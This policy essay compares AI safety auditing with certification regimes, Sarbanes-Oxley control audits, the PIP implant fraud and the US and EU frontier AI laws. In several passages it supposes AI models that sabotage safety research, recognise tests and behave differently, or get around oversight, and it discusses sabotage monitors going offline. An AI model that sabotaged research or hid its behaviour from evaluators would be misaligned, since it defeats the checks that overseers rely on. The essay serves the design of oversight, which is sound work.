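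This is good evidence that certification goes along with business success. Matching helps, but researchers can match companies only on recorded data, and capable managers may make a company more likely both to seek a certificate and to thrive. The outcomes also don't include product quality. Certified companies may have sold more because their products were better or because large customers buy only from certified suppliers. An AI developer could likewise win customers by getting certified without making its models any safer.

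The evidence on ISO 14001 is more relevant here because it concerns harm to outsiders. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash's *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005) studied about 3,700 US facilities under the Clean Air Act and found that joining ISO 14001 improved their compliance with government regulations. Their *Covenants with Weak Swords*, published the same year, found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than others did. Both papers used statistical models to account for the possibility that cleaner facilities were more likely to join, but these corrections depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

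Potoski and Prakash suggest that facilities take costly steps they would not take on their own because the standard's good reputation makes membership worth having. The "weak swords" of the title are the standard's modest enforcement, which relies on outside audits without public disclosure of the results. If they are right, a fairly weakly enforced process audit can reduce a real harm. But these facilities, like the factories Bennear studied, also faced outside scrutiny of their emissions.

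An average can also hide companies that get the certificate but ignore the standard. In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification* (2011), Deepa Aravind and Petra Christmann found that facilities with ISO 14001 certificates varied in how thoroughly they put its requirements into practice. Those that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance afterwards than those that implemented it poorly. All of them had passed the audit, so an outsider could not use the certificate to tell them apart.

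This is the decoupling Power described, measured with data from facilities rather than inferred from anecdotes. It also helps explain why only some studies of certification find a benefit, since the result depends on the mix of serious and nominal adopters in the sample.

Christmann and Glen Taylor (2006) studied ISO 9000-certified companies in China and found that how seriously they followed the standard depended on what their customers wanted, how closely those customers monitored them, and whether the customers were likely to punish them for falling short. An AI developer's business customers will notice if an agent breaks their code, but they are much less able to notice a disposition to sabotage safety research, because they never ask the agent to do that research.

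### Breast implants from a certified factory

A certificate can be badly misleading when a manufacturer lies, as the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) did. PIP sold breast implants around the world and filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its documents. French health authorities discovered the fraud in 2010, and a court later sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison.

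Under EU law at the time, PIP needed approval from a notified body, a firm that a government has designated to assess products or quality systems before sale. In 1997, PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which assessed its quality system and the design of the implants. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always announcing the visit in advance. It never had the implants themselves inspected and never examined PIP's business records. Mas told the police that his staff hid the evidence when the auditors were coming.

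A German woman, Elisabeth Schmitt, received PIP implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP used the wrong silicone. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law had required of the firm.

In February 2017, the EU court held in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or look at a manufacturer's business records. But if the body had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfill its obligations. The court also held that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to determine when a patient could claim damages from one.

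In October 2018 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, set aside an appeal ruling that had cleared TÜV Rheinland. In May 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the firm negligent and held it liable to some of the women who had sued.

A better process audit could have exposed the fraud at PIP. An auditor who compared how much medical gel the company bought with how many implants it sold would have had reason to investigate. A simple property test could also have exposed it, since a laboratory can cut open an implant and analyze the gel. TÜV Rheinland's audit relied on an account of PIP's practices from the people committing the fraud.

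The EU later adopted a 2017 regulation on medical devices that requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test a sample of devices, or a sample from the production process, against the approved documents. Auditors could check an AI company's safeguards in a similar way. Without warning, they could send dangerous requests through the live product and check that the filter described in the documents is the one in operation. This would work less well for a model's dispositions, because the model may recognize the test and behave differently.

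### What the EU AI Act requires instead

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores exams, to have a quality management system. Under Article 17, the quality management system must include written policies and procedures for design, testing, data, risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The provider must also ensure that the AI system itself meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. A general-purpose model is not high-risk merely because it is powerful, but its developer has separate duties, which a voluntary EU Code of Practice helps developers meet.

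Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that amendments postponing the high-risk rules took effect on July 27, 2026. The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to standalone high-risk systems, and from August 2, 2028 to those built into other products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to give companies the standards they need before the rules apply.

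In October 2025, the European standards bodies released prEN 18286, a draft standard for quality management under the EU AI Act, for public comment. If the European Commission accepts the final version and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, it will become a "harmonised" standard, meaning that companies that follow it will be legally presumed to meet the duties it covers.

Many people expected ISO/IEC 42001 to fill this role. The Commission's Joint Research Centre objected in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that the international standards start from the organization and its objectives, while the Act is about products and the risks they pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company could manage AI well for its own purposes and still sell a hiring tool that treats some applicants unfairly.

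The objection seems right, given how the standard defines objectives and effectiveness. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) likewise notes that an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not automatically bring compliance with the Act. iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists a European edition of the standard with a 2026 date, but adopting an international standard in Europe does not by itself make it harmonised under the Act.

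*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes how a provider could combine a management system with product tests. For each class of hazard, the provider would choose controls, specify the tests that show whether they work, and make someone responsible. It would then use the results in an argument about the remaining risk, and decide in advance which changes to the system would require new tests. The management system would make sure that the tests happen and somebody acts on the results, but the case for safety would rest on the product tests.

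The Act is less demanding about who does the checking. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that it does not require independent external audits of all AI systems. For most standalone high-risk uses, the provider assesses its own quality management system and technical documents, then declares that the product complies. For some biometric systems, such as certain kinds of remote face recognition, a notified body audits the quality management system, reviews the technical documents, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It can ask for access to the trained model if other reasonable means of checking are not enough.

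A company that builds a frontier model into software for screening job applicants would usually assess itself, under a duty that takes effect in December 2027.

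## Internal control audits under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Public companies in the United States also assess their own internal controls, but executives have to certify the result, and at larger companies an outside auditor checks the controls every year. Congress introduced these duties in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Auditors had given both companies clean opinions on accounts that were badly wrong.

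An internal control is a company procedure meant to prevent or detect a particular kind of error or breach. For example, many companies don't let the employee who approves a payment also send it. An AI developer's control could be to require someone outside the product team to read a model's test results before anyone may release it.

### Who signs, who assesses and who audits

| Section of the act | Who acts | What they must do | Penalty for a false or missing statement |
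|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | Certify in each quarterly and annual report that they know of no material falsehood in it, have evaluated the controls, and have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about serious deficiencies | Civil action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), including fines and bans from running public companies |
| 404(a) | Management | Assess once a year whether controls over financial reporting are effective, and publish the conclusion | Civil action by the SEC |
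| 404(b) | Outside auditor | Audit those controls and publish a separate opinion | Discipline by the SEC or the audit regulator |
| 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | Certify that the report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison if they know it is false, or $5 million and 20 years if they act willfully |

Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company that had overstated its profits by billions of dollars, was the first chief executive to face charges over a false certification. His lawyers argued that subordinates had run the fraud without telling him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Penalizing executives for knowingly certifying false reports can give them a reason not to find out whether the reports are accurate. Section 302 partly counters this, because an executive who never looked at the controls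 can't honestly certify having evaluated them.

### Testing a control

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Sarbanes-Oxley created, sets the rules for these audits. Under its standard *AS 2201*, auditors start from the accounts and work down to individual controls. Suppose a company sells $400 million of industrial ovens a year and may record a sale only after the customer receives the oven. The auditors decide that an error of $5 million would be material.

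Auditors begin by choosing the accounts where a material error could plausibly occur, such as revenue, which is large and tempting to inflate. They then ask what could go wrong. For example, salespeople whose bonuses depend on December sales might record sales of ovens that won't arrive until January. To find out where this could happen, an auditor usually follows a sale from the order to the ledger, using the same documents and software as the staff and asking them what they do at each step.

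The auditors next select a control that would catch the error. In this example, an accountant outside the sales department matches every sale from the last ten days of December to a delivery receipt from the shipping company. The auditors don't have to test other controls that would catch the same error, or any control whose failure could not lead to a material error.

The auditors test the control's design before its operation. A well-designed control would work if a competent person carried it out as written. If the accountant got the receipts from the sales department, the control could fail on design even if she never skipped a match, because a salesperson could forge a receipt. To test operation, the auditors can ask her what she does, watch her, inspect her records, or repeat some of the matches themselves. The PCAOB ranks these methods in that order, from weakest to strongest, and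 does not accept asking alone.

The design test resembles an adequacy review of a single control, so the audit goes beyond checking that staff followed the rules. The test works because accountants know what a false sale looks like and can reason about whether the procedure would catch it. Unlike AI developers, who write their own frameworks, the company can't write the criteria for its own audit. Management and auditors have to use the same recognized framework, usually one published by COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations.

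It would be risky for AI audits to copy the rule that the auditors' opinion covers controls as they stood on a single date, usually the end of the financial year. If a company replaces a broken control in September and the new one runs for long enough to test, the auditors can still give a clean opinion on controls. A safeguard failure like the eleven-month classifier gap at Anthropic could therefore be missing from an annual opinion if the company fixed it in time. Accountants can tolerate this partly because their audit of the accounts covers the whole year. An AI audit would need to cover the whole period directly.

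### A material weakness when the accounts are correct

Auditors grade a control deficiency by how likely it is to let an error through and how large the error could be. A material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or promptly detect a material misstatement. A significant deficiency is less serious but still deserves the audit committee's attention. Auditors must report significant deficiencies to the committee in writing, but they must publish an adverse opinion on the controls only if they find a material weakness.

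A control weakness can be material even if it has not yet caused an error. Suppose the accountant at the oven company left in October and nobody took over matching sales to delivery receipts. The auditors trace every late December sale to its receipt and find no errors. But $40 million of sales went through without a match, and the PCAOB notes that an account can generally be overstated by as much as its recorded amount. The possible error is therefore $40 million, eight times the amount that would be material.

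The auditors then look for another control that might have compensated. The finance chief compares each month's revenue with a forecast, but she would notice only a difference of about $15 million or more. Her check would miss a $5 million error, so the company has a material weakness. The auditors give an adverse opinion on its controls and a clean opinion on its accounts.

A safety regulator should want this kind of finding because it catches a company that has merely been lucky.

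### How often companies admitted the weakness in time

In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Sarah Rice and David Weber (2012) studied companies that had to restate (publish corrected versions of) their accounts because of errors that stemmed from weak controls. Only about a third had disclosed a material weakness while their accounts were still wrong, and that share declined over time. Companies were less likely to disclose one if they were large, needed to raise outside money, or had a large audit firm.

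This result is discouraging for a well-funded system backed by criminal penalties. It suggests that when a weak control let a serious error through, the weakness usually went undetected or undisclosed. But Rice and Weber studied only failures, so their figure doesn't measure how often a clean opinion on controls is wrong.

Incentives may be part of the reason. In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), the same researchers and Biyu Wu examined what happened to companies after a restatement. They found no evidence that companies that had hidden their weaknesses were more likely to be penalized. Companies that had disclosed a weakness beforehand were more likely to be sued and to lose managers and auditors. A finance chief could reasonably conclude that it was safer not to disclose a weakness.

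Hollis Ashbaugh-Skaife and colleagues (2008) found that companies that disclosed control deficiencies had less reliable accruals than other companies, and that accruals became more reliable at companies whose auditors confirmed that the problems had been fixed. Accruals are the entries accountants make for money that has not yet changed hands, such as an estimate of how many customers will never pay. Researchers can measure their reliability because the cash eventually arrives or doesn't. The comparison can't fully separate the effect of bad controls from other troubles that a badly run company would have anyway.

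Peter Iliev (2010) got better evidence on cause by comparing companies on either side of a cutoff in the rules. Companies whose publicly held shares were worth less than $75 million could delay compliance with section 404. The companies that had to comply reported earnings more cautiously, which was roughly what Congress wanted. But their audit fees about doubled, and compliance reduced the market value of small companies on net.

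Those costs date from 2004, when auditors worked under an earlier standard and tested many controls that hardly mattered. The PCAOB replaced that standard in 2007 with the approach now in AS 2201. In 2025 the US Government Accountability Office found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company became subject to section 404(b).

Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay (2017) estimated that small companies exempt from these audits together saved about $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. But some of them didn't disclose or fix bad controls, which the researchers estimate lowered their future earnings by $719 million. These estimates depend on a model of which companies were hiding weaknesses, but they still suggest that self-assessment is noticeably worse when nobody checks it.

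The SEC may soon exempt many more companies from the auditor's opinion on internal controls. Its May 2026 proposal would drop that requirement for most public companies but keep management's own assessment for all of them, according to Weaver's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Changes to Filer Status and Registered Offerings*. Gibson Dunn's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations* reports the SEC's estimate that 26.7% of companies would become newly exempt. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objected in a letter to the SEC that Congress meant lighter duties to help new companies temporarily, whereas the proposal would make them the permanent default.

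Under a reform proposed by the SEC, auditor attestation would be required only for companies with at least $2 billion in publicly held shares and at least 60 months of reporting (Venable, *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform*, 2026). A newly listed AI developer of any size would therefore be exempt from an audit of its financial controls for about five years.

### Inspecting the auditors

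The PCAOB's staff inspect audit firms by reviewing the work on some of their audits. The most serious finding, a "Part I.A" deficiency, means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion on the accounts, the controls or both. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists audits of internal control among the areas where deficiencies recurred from 2022 to 2024.

The deficiency rate has fallen a great deal recently. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB found such deficiencies in 46% of audits in 2023. The rate fell to 38% in 2024 and 23% in 2025, when inspectors looked at parts of 780 audits, according to Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026). At the Big Four firms, which audit about 80% of the US market by value, it fell from 20% to 8%. The improvement is smaller over a longer period, because the Big Four's rate was only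 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025).

Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate how often an ordinary audit is deficient. A deficient audit also doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. Inspectors examined 312 audits at the six largest firms in 2025, and only one restatement followed, according to the Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026). The center represents the audit industry, but its point is sound. An inspection is closer to a process audit, since inspectors mainly check whether the auditor did enough work.

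It is unclear whether the auditors or the inspectors changed. George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years at the PCAOB, doubts the Big Four's results in a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). He puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been between 14% and 17%. He suspects the board or the SEC may have removed some findings, though he concedes this is speculation.

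The firms have a different explanation. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff for the drop in its rate from 28% to 5% in a year, as Ho and Flook (2026) report in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Both explanations could be partly true.

Kramer's suspicion comes from what has happened to the PCAOB. The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, but the Senate removed the clause. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, according to CFO Dive. Its staff shrank by about 5%, and in July 2026 it appointed a council to advise on modernizing inspections, Canadian Accountant reports. Enforcement had already slowed in 2025, when the PCAOB completed 28 cases over audits before its chair left in July and five in the rest of the year, according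 to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026).

The PCAOB still inspects audit firms and publishes the results. But the deficiency rate it reports depends on how hard its inspectors look, so a weaker regulator could report a lower rate even if audits had not improved. Some researchers have proposed a similar body to oversee AI auditors, and its figures would have the same problem.

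### The accounts as a second check

Financial auditors test a company's figures directly as well as relying on its controls. They ask the bank how much money the company has, write to customers to confirm what they owe, and watch staff count the inventory. Much of this evidence is held by people outside the company, who often have no reason to help it lie. For example, a customer who owes $1 million is unlikely to confirm a debt of $2 million.

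The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after two banks in the Philippines said documents showing €1.9 billion in accounts with them were false. The banks' answer settled the matter faster than any review of Wirecard's procedures could have.

Under AS 2201, an auditor may not give an opinion on a company's financial controls without also auditing its accounts. Strong controls let auditors do fewer direct checks of the accounts. A material error in the accounts that the controls would have missed is an indicator of a material weakness in the controls, as is a restatement or any fraud by senior managers.

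No outside party can confirm some numbers in the accounts, such as the estimated current value of an acquired business. These estimates are the closest thing in accounting to a claim about a model's disposition, and auditors find them hard to test. Ho and Flook report that testing estimates was one of the most common sources of deficiency at both BDO and Grant Thornton, which had the highest deficiency rates of the six largest firms. Even these estimates can eventually be checked against what the business earns.

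### Certifying the safety of a model

Under a law modeled on section 302, an AI developer's chief executive could certify that staff ran every test the framework requires on the released version, that she has read the results, and that the board knows of every serious gap in the safeguards. If she lied, investigators could use logs and emails to prove it. She would also have a personal reason to ask awkward questions before signing. At public companies, executives often make their subordinates sign similar statements first, which gives the subordinates a reason to ask such questions too.

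An executive's certification that a model is safe would add much less. She might sincerely believe that the model had no disposition to sabotage research and be wrong, and section 906 punishes only people who know that the statement is false. If no one can establish that the model has this disposition, it will also be hard to prove that she knew about it.

The duty to disclose a material weakness may be the most valuable part of Sarbanes-Oxley to copy. For AI, a material weakness would roughly be a gap in the safeguards that leaves a reasonable possibility of a catastrophic failure getting through unnoticed. Anthropic's classifier gap might have qualified even if nobody had used it to get help with a weapon. A sabotage monitor that had been off for three months might also qualify, even if the model had behaved perfectly during that time. Illinois's law on frontier developers already has a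 clause on internal controls.

Lawmakers would have to set the threshold, though. At the oven company, the judgment depended mostly on the $5 million figure. A regulator could choose a similar figure for a filter, perhaps treating it as materially weak if a known type of attack gets through more than 5% of the time, but no such figure would work yet for a disposition to deceive.

Publishing a weakness immediately would also be more dangerous than it is for financial controls, since it could show attackers which safeguard was down. The developer could instead tell the regulator at once and publish after the repair. Work by Rice, Weber and Wu suggests that the penalty for hiding a weakness should also be clearly heavier than the consequences of admitting one.

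### Internal audit inside an AI company

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board instead of to the managers they examine. They can be very effective. At WorldCom, internal auditors under Cynthia Cooper followed entries through the ledger and uncovered $3.8 billion of ordinary expenses that staff had recorded as investments, even though the finance chief had asked Cooper to postpone the audit.

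*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same kind of team for AI developers. The team would cover much that model tests leave out, such as the security of a model's weights and the company's own use of unreleased models. The paper compares three places the auditors could look.

| Where the auditors look | Example | Cost and disruption | How quickly findings go out of date |
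|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Whether tests for dangerous capabilities reflect what it can do | High | Quickly |
| The systems around it | Whether monitoring raises an alert, and whether staff respond | Medium | At a medium pace |
| Governance | Whether the right people approved a release with the right information | Low | Slowly |

A company that wanted the cheapest audit with the longest-lasting results would choose a governance audit. Power described this drift toward things that can be audited, and Gomez and colleagues recognize the danger. They cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, where staff kept risk registers and written policies but left a known software flaw unpatched. They recommend combining all three kinds of audit, although this is the most expensive option.

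Under one proposal, an internal head of audit would bring in outside specialists when needed. The specialists would add expertise and credibility, while the most sensitive material could stay with employees. Audits would be annual by default, but major models appear about every 110 days by one estimate, so an annual audit could miss two releases in a row. The proposal therefore includes more frequent audits where risk is highest, automated monitoring of some controls, and rapid six-to-eight-week reviews after a surprise.

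These designs are sensible, but Gomez and colleagues offer no results from an AI company that has tried them. What an audit could establish would depend heavily on the auditor's access. Gomez and colleagues point out that an auditor who can read policies but can't interview staff or see incident records can judge only how a control was designed, not whether it works.

Stock exchange rules may not push companies to set up internal audit soon after listing. *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* (Cohn, 2026) describes a plan to give newly listed companies up to five years to do so. The internal auditors' professional body opposes the plan.

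An internal audit team could apply most of AS 2201's method to access controls, release approvals and filters, where staff can define failure and test for it. For a model's dispositions, the team would lack the outside evidence that financial auditors can get from banks and customers, because no third party has a separate record of what the model would do in a new situation.

AI also has no routine equivalent of a restatement. Developers sometimes disclose that an earlier safeguard failed, as Anthropic did with its classifier, but they have no general duty to publish corrected versions of old risk reports. If they did, researchers could eventually count how many of the reports that proved wrong had included a warning about the weakness, as Rice and Weber did for accounting.

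## What the frontier AI laws require to be checked

California, New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. None of the three states limits how dangerous a model may be. The European Union's rules focus more on the model itself by requiring developers to test their most capable models, but until August 2026 the EU could not fine a developer for failing to do so.

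California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) takes effect the same day, but developers have until 2028 to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow its safety and security chapter to show that they meet binding duties in the EU AI Act.

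Most of the states' duties fall on large frontier developers. These are companies that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The EU's duties start at 10^25 operations.

| Duty | Where it applies | Kind of check | Who checks | What counts as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework on catastrophic risk | All three states | Process | State attorney general; in Illinois also an auditor | The framework is missing or leaves out a required topic |
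| Follow the framework | All three states | Process, unless the framework promises a result | The same | The developer doesn't do what it wrote |
| Summarize risk assessments and their results when releasing a model | All three states | Process | The same | The summary is missing or incomplete |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All three states | Process or property, depending on the statement | The same | A false statement, unless the developer made it reasonably and in good faith |
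| Report critical safety incidents | All three states | Outcome | A state agency and the attorney general | The report is late or missing |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Illinois, from 2028 | Process | Attorney general | The developer has no audit done, or doesn't publish the report |
| Test the model with state-of-the-art methods | EU | Property | The developer, usually outside evaluators, and the EU's AI Office | Inadequate testing, as a breach of the AI Act |
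| Release the model only if its risk is acceptable | EU Code | Property, judged by the developer's own criteria | The developer and the AI Office | Release despite unacceptable risk, if it also breaches the AI Act |
| Report serious incidents | EU | Outcome | The AI Office and national authorities | The report is late or missing |

The state laws mainly require developers to have a framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, whose list of topics closely follows California's, requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters. These include setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, reducing risk when a model crosses one, protecting unreleased models from theft, and managing the risk that a model used inside the company will get around oversight. A developer could meet this requirement by accurately describing a weak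 approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of an earlier version of California's bill, notes that the bill set no particular standards for developers' plans.

Transparency reports contain better evidence about models, because large developers have to summarize the results of their risk assessments. But the developer chooses the tests. California's July 2025 draft would have made these reports more useful to outside researchers by requiring developers to explain how far outsiders could reproduce their assessments and how much access any outside tester had before release. The later template covers only "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

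### The annual audit in Illinois

SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. The main thing it adds to what other states' laws require is the audit, which Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes as part of a shift from disclosure to independent verification. How much the audit verifies depends on what the auditor has to examine.

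Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with section 10 of the act. That section covers the framework, transparency reports, regular summaries of the risk from internal use, and false statements. Other sections cover incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so an auditor could write a complete report without looking at either.

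The auditor's report must describe whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10. It must also explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The act doesn't define "substantially" or "material". Suppose a framework requires sabotage tests before every release, and the developer skipped them for one of its ten releases. One auditor might reasonably find substantial compliance, but another might disagree because the untested model was the most capable of the ten. A financial auditor can compare an error in dollars with the company's profits, but AI auditors have no common unit for weighing a skipped test against a document published late.

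The clause on internal controls may be more useful. The auditor has to consider, among other things, whether the developer has put senior people in charge of carrying out its duties and given them enough power. As in a Sarbanes-Oxley audit, the auditor could report a weakness before it causes harm. But Illinois does not require the auditor to conclude whether the controls are effective, and the act has no equivalent of a material weakness. So if a sabotage monitor had been off for three months, one auditor might make it the main finding and another might mention it only briefly.

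This is a compliance audit in Homewood and colleagues' sense, because the developer writes most of the criteria. For example, the developer's framework might call for an investigation if a model commits sabotage in more than 5% of simulated research tasks. If the rate is 3%, the developer complies without investigating. The auditor could say that 5% seems far too high, but the act gives no basis for calling that threshold a violation.

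The developer can also change the figure. If it makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Having to explain the change may embarrass a developer that is obviously lowering its standards. But a developer can be fined for failing to follow its framework and usually can't be for writing a modest one, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise less.

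The penalties are small for companies of this size. Under the bill the Illinois General Assembly passed, a developer could owe up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and only the attorney general can sue. For a company with annual revenue just over $500 million, the maximum for a first violation is about 0.2% of that revenue. An unfavorable audit report does not trigger a fine by itself, but it could give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its own framework.

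The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow.

The state also receives the redacted copy. Officials can request access to the report, but the act allows redactions there too. The developer has to keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so investigators might still obtain it in a lawsuit. The act exempts unredacted audit reports in the state's possession from public records requests, which suggests that lawmakers expected officials to hold some. But the attorney general may ordinarily have to decide whether to sue without seeing the most sensitive findings.

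### Where the audit could reach the model

According to DLA Piper (2026), the Illinois audit covers the part of the law on frameworks. That part also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models, and to check such statements an auditor has to look at evidence about the models as well as paperwork.

Suppose a developer states in its transparency report that a new model is very unlikely to sabotage research, but its own tests found sabotage in one run out of 50. An auditor who compared the two would have good reason to call the statement misleading. If the tests had been too weak to find the sabotage, the developer could probably rely on the act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban can therefore expose a developer that knows more than it admits, but it does much less about dangers the developer has missed.

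If a framework commits the developer to a result, such as a filter that stops 95% of known attacks, the audit would also have to examine the model. Auditors assessing internal controls could also end up examining the model if they decide to test whether a filter works.

The act is less clear about whether the auditor may run such tests. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. The act does not specifically mention access to models or interviews with staff. An auditor could argue that a model is necessary material, and a developer could reply that its test records are enough.

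The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes two proposals from June 2026 that are more explicit. Anthropic suggested a law under which evaluators would get access to a developer's most capable models and be asked to say publicly whether they disagreed with the developer's risk assessment. Under a draft federal bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, licensed auditors would check twice a year whether a developer complies and whether its framework is adequate. Illinois requires auditors to check only compliance, though they may also give an opinion on adequacy.

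### Turning one commitment into controls

An Illinois auditor will have to turn a framework's general language into testable criteria. Homewood and colleagues suggest identifying the objective behind each commitment, then having the company, or a firm it hires, design controls to achieve that objective before the review begins.

Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers flag vague commitments as needing more detail. They quote one from Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may" consult outside experts before making final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. An audit report could truthfully list that commitment as met whether the company had consulted ten experts or none.

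Now suppose the company makes the commitment firm. Whenever staff think a model may have crossed a capability threshold, two outside experts must review the assessments before anyone approves its release. The objective is for the person who decides to hear informed criticism in time to act on it. The company could use these controls:

| Control | Evidence the auditor could sample | What would fail |
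|---|---|---|
| A named manager sends the assessments to two qualified outsiders | Emails and contracts, and the experts' own confirmation | Only one expert received them |
| The experts see the full test results and have ten working days | Access logs and dates | They received a summary the night before the decision |
| The manager answers each serious criticism in writing | The criticisms and the replies | A criticism has no reply |
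| The person who approves the release reads the criticisms and replies first | Timestamps and an interview | The approval came first |

This is an improvement because a company that had ignored the experts would now fail the audit, and the auditor could get some evidence from people outside the company, much as a financial auditor writes to a client's bank for evidence. A developer makes few such decisions in a year, so the auditor might check all of them instead of a sample.

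But suppose both experts wrote that the sabotage tests were too easy for the model to recognize, the manager replied that the company disagreed, and the executive read the exchange and approved the release. The company would pass all four controls. To find the problem, the auditor would have to judge whether the experts were right about the model and the tests.

Homewood and colleagues also describe grading a process's maturity on a five-level scale instead of marking controls yes or no. Their example is a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the third level, which companies often choose as their target, staff make forecasts consistently and managers use them in decisions. Only the fifth level requires the forecasts to be consistently accurate, and at that level a reviewer can recalculate the accuracy scores. A company could therefore reach the third level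 with forecasts that were nearly always wrong.

### How California and New York lost their audits

California nearly adopted an audit requirement before Illinois did. A 2024 bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to assess their models and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state should act before a catastrophe, but wanted rules based more firmly on evidence about how AI was developing. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he also objected that the bill applied strict standards based on a model's size without enough regard to whether people used it in high-risk settings.

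Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. The report favored public transparency but said that "transparency alone is insufficient", citing tobacco companies, which had distorted the public's understanding. It concluded that independent verification was necessary to check an industry's claims about itself.

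In July 2025 an Assembly committee sought to put that advice into practice by adding to SB 53 an annual audit of whether a developer followed its own safety protocol. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The bill became law that September without the audit requirement. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the bill.

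Earlier versions of California bills on health care AI and companion chatbots had also included audits. The committee later offered a possible explanation for why so many of the state's audit proposals had failed. In a letter about a separate bill on auditors, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups had called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". They complained that auditors lacked common procedures, rules of professional conduct and enough resources for complicated work. They wanted certified auditors who would face consequences for misconduct and keep companies' secrets.

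These objections are reasonable, since an incompetent auditor could reassure the public about a dangerous model or leak information about how to build one. But the July draft would have given the industry more than four years to prepare, and a firm has little reason to train AI auditors if no one has to hire them. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, the state might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The attorney general can sue a developer for ignoring its framework, but would first have to learn of the violation, perhaps from a whistleblower.

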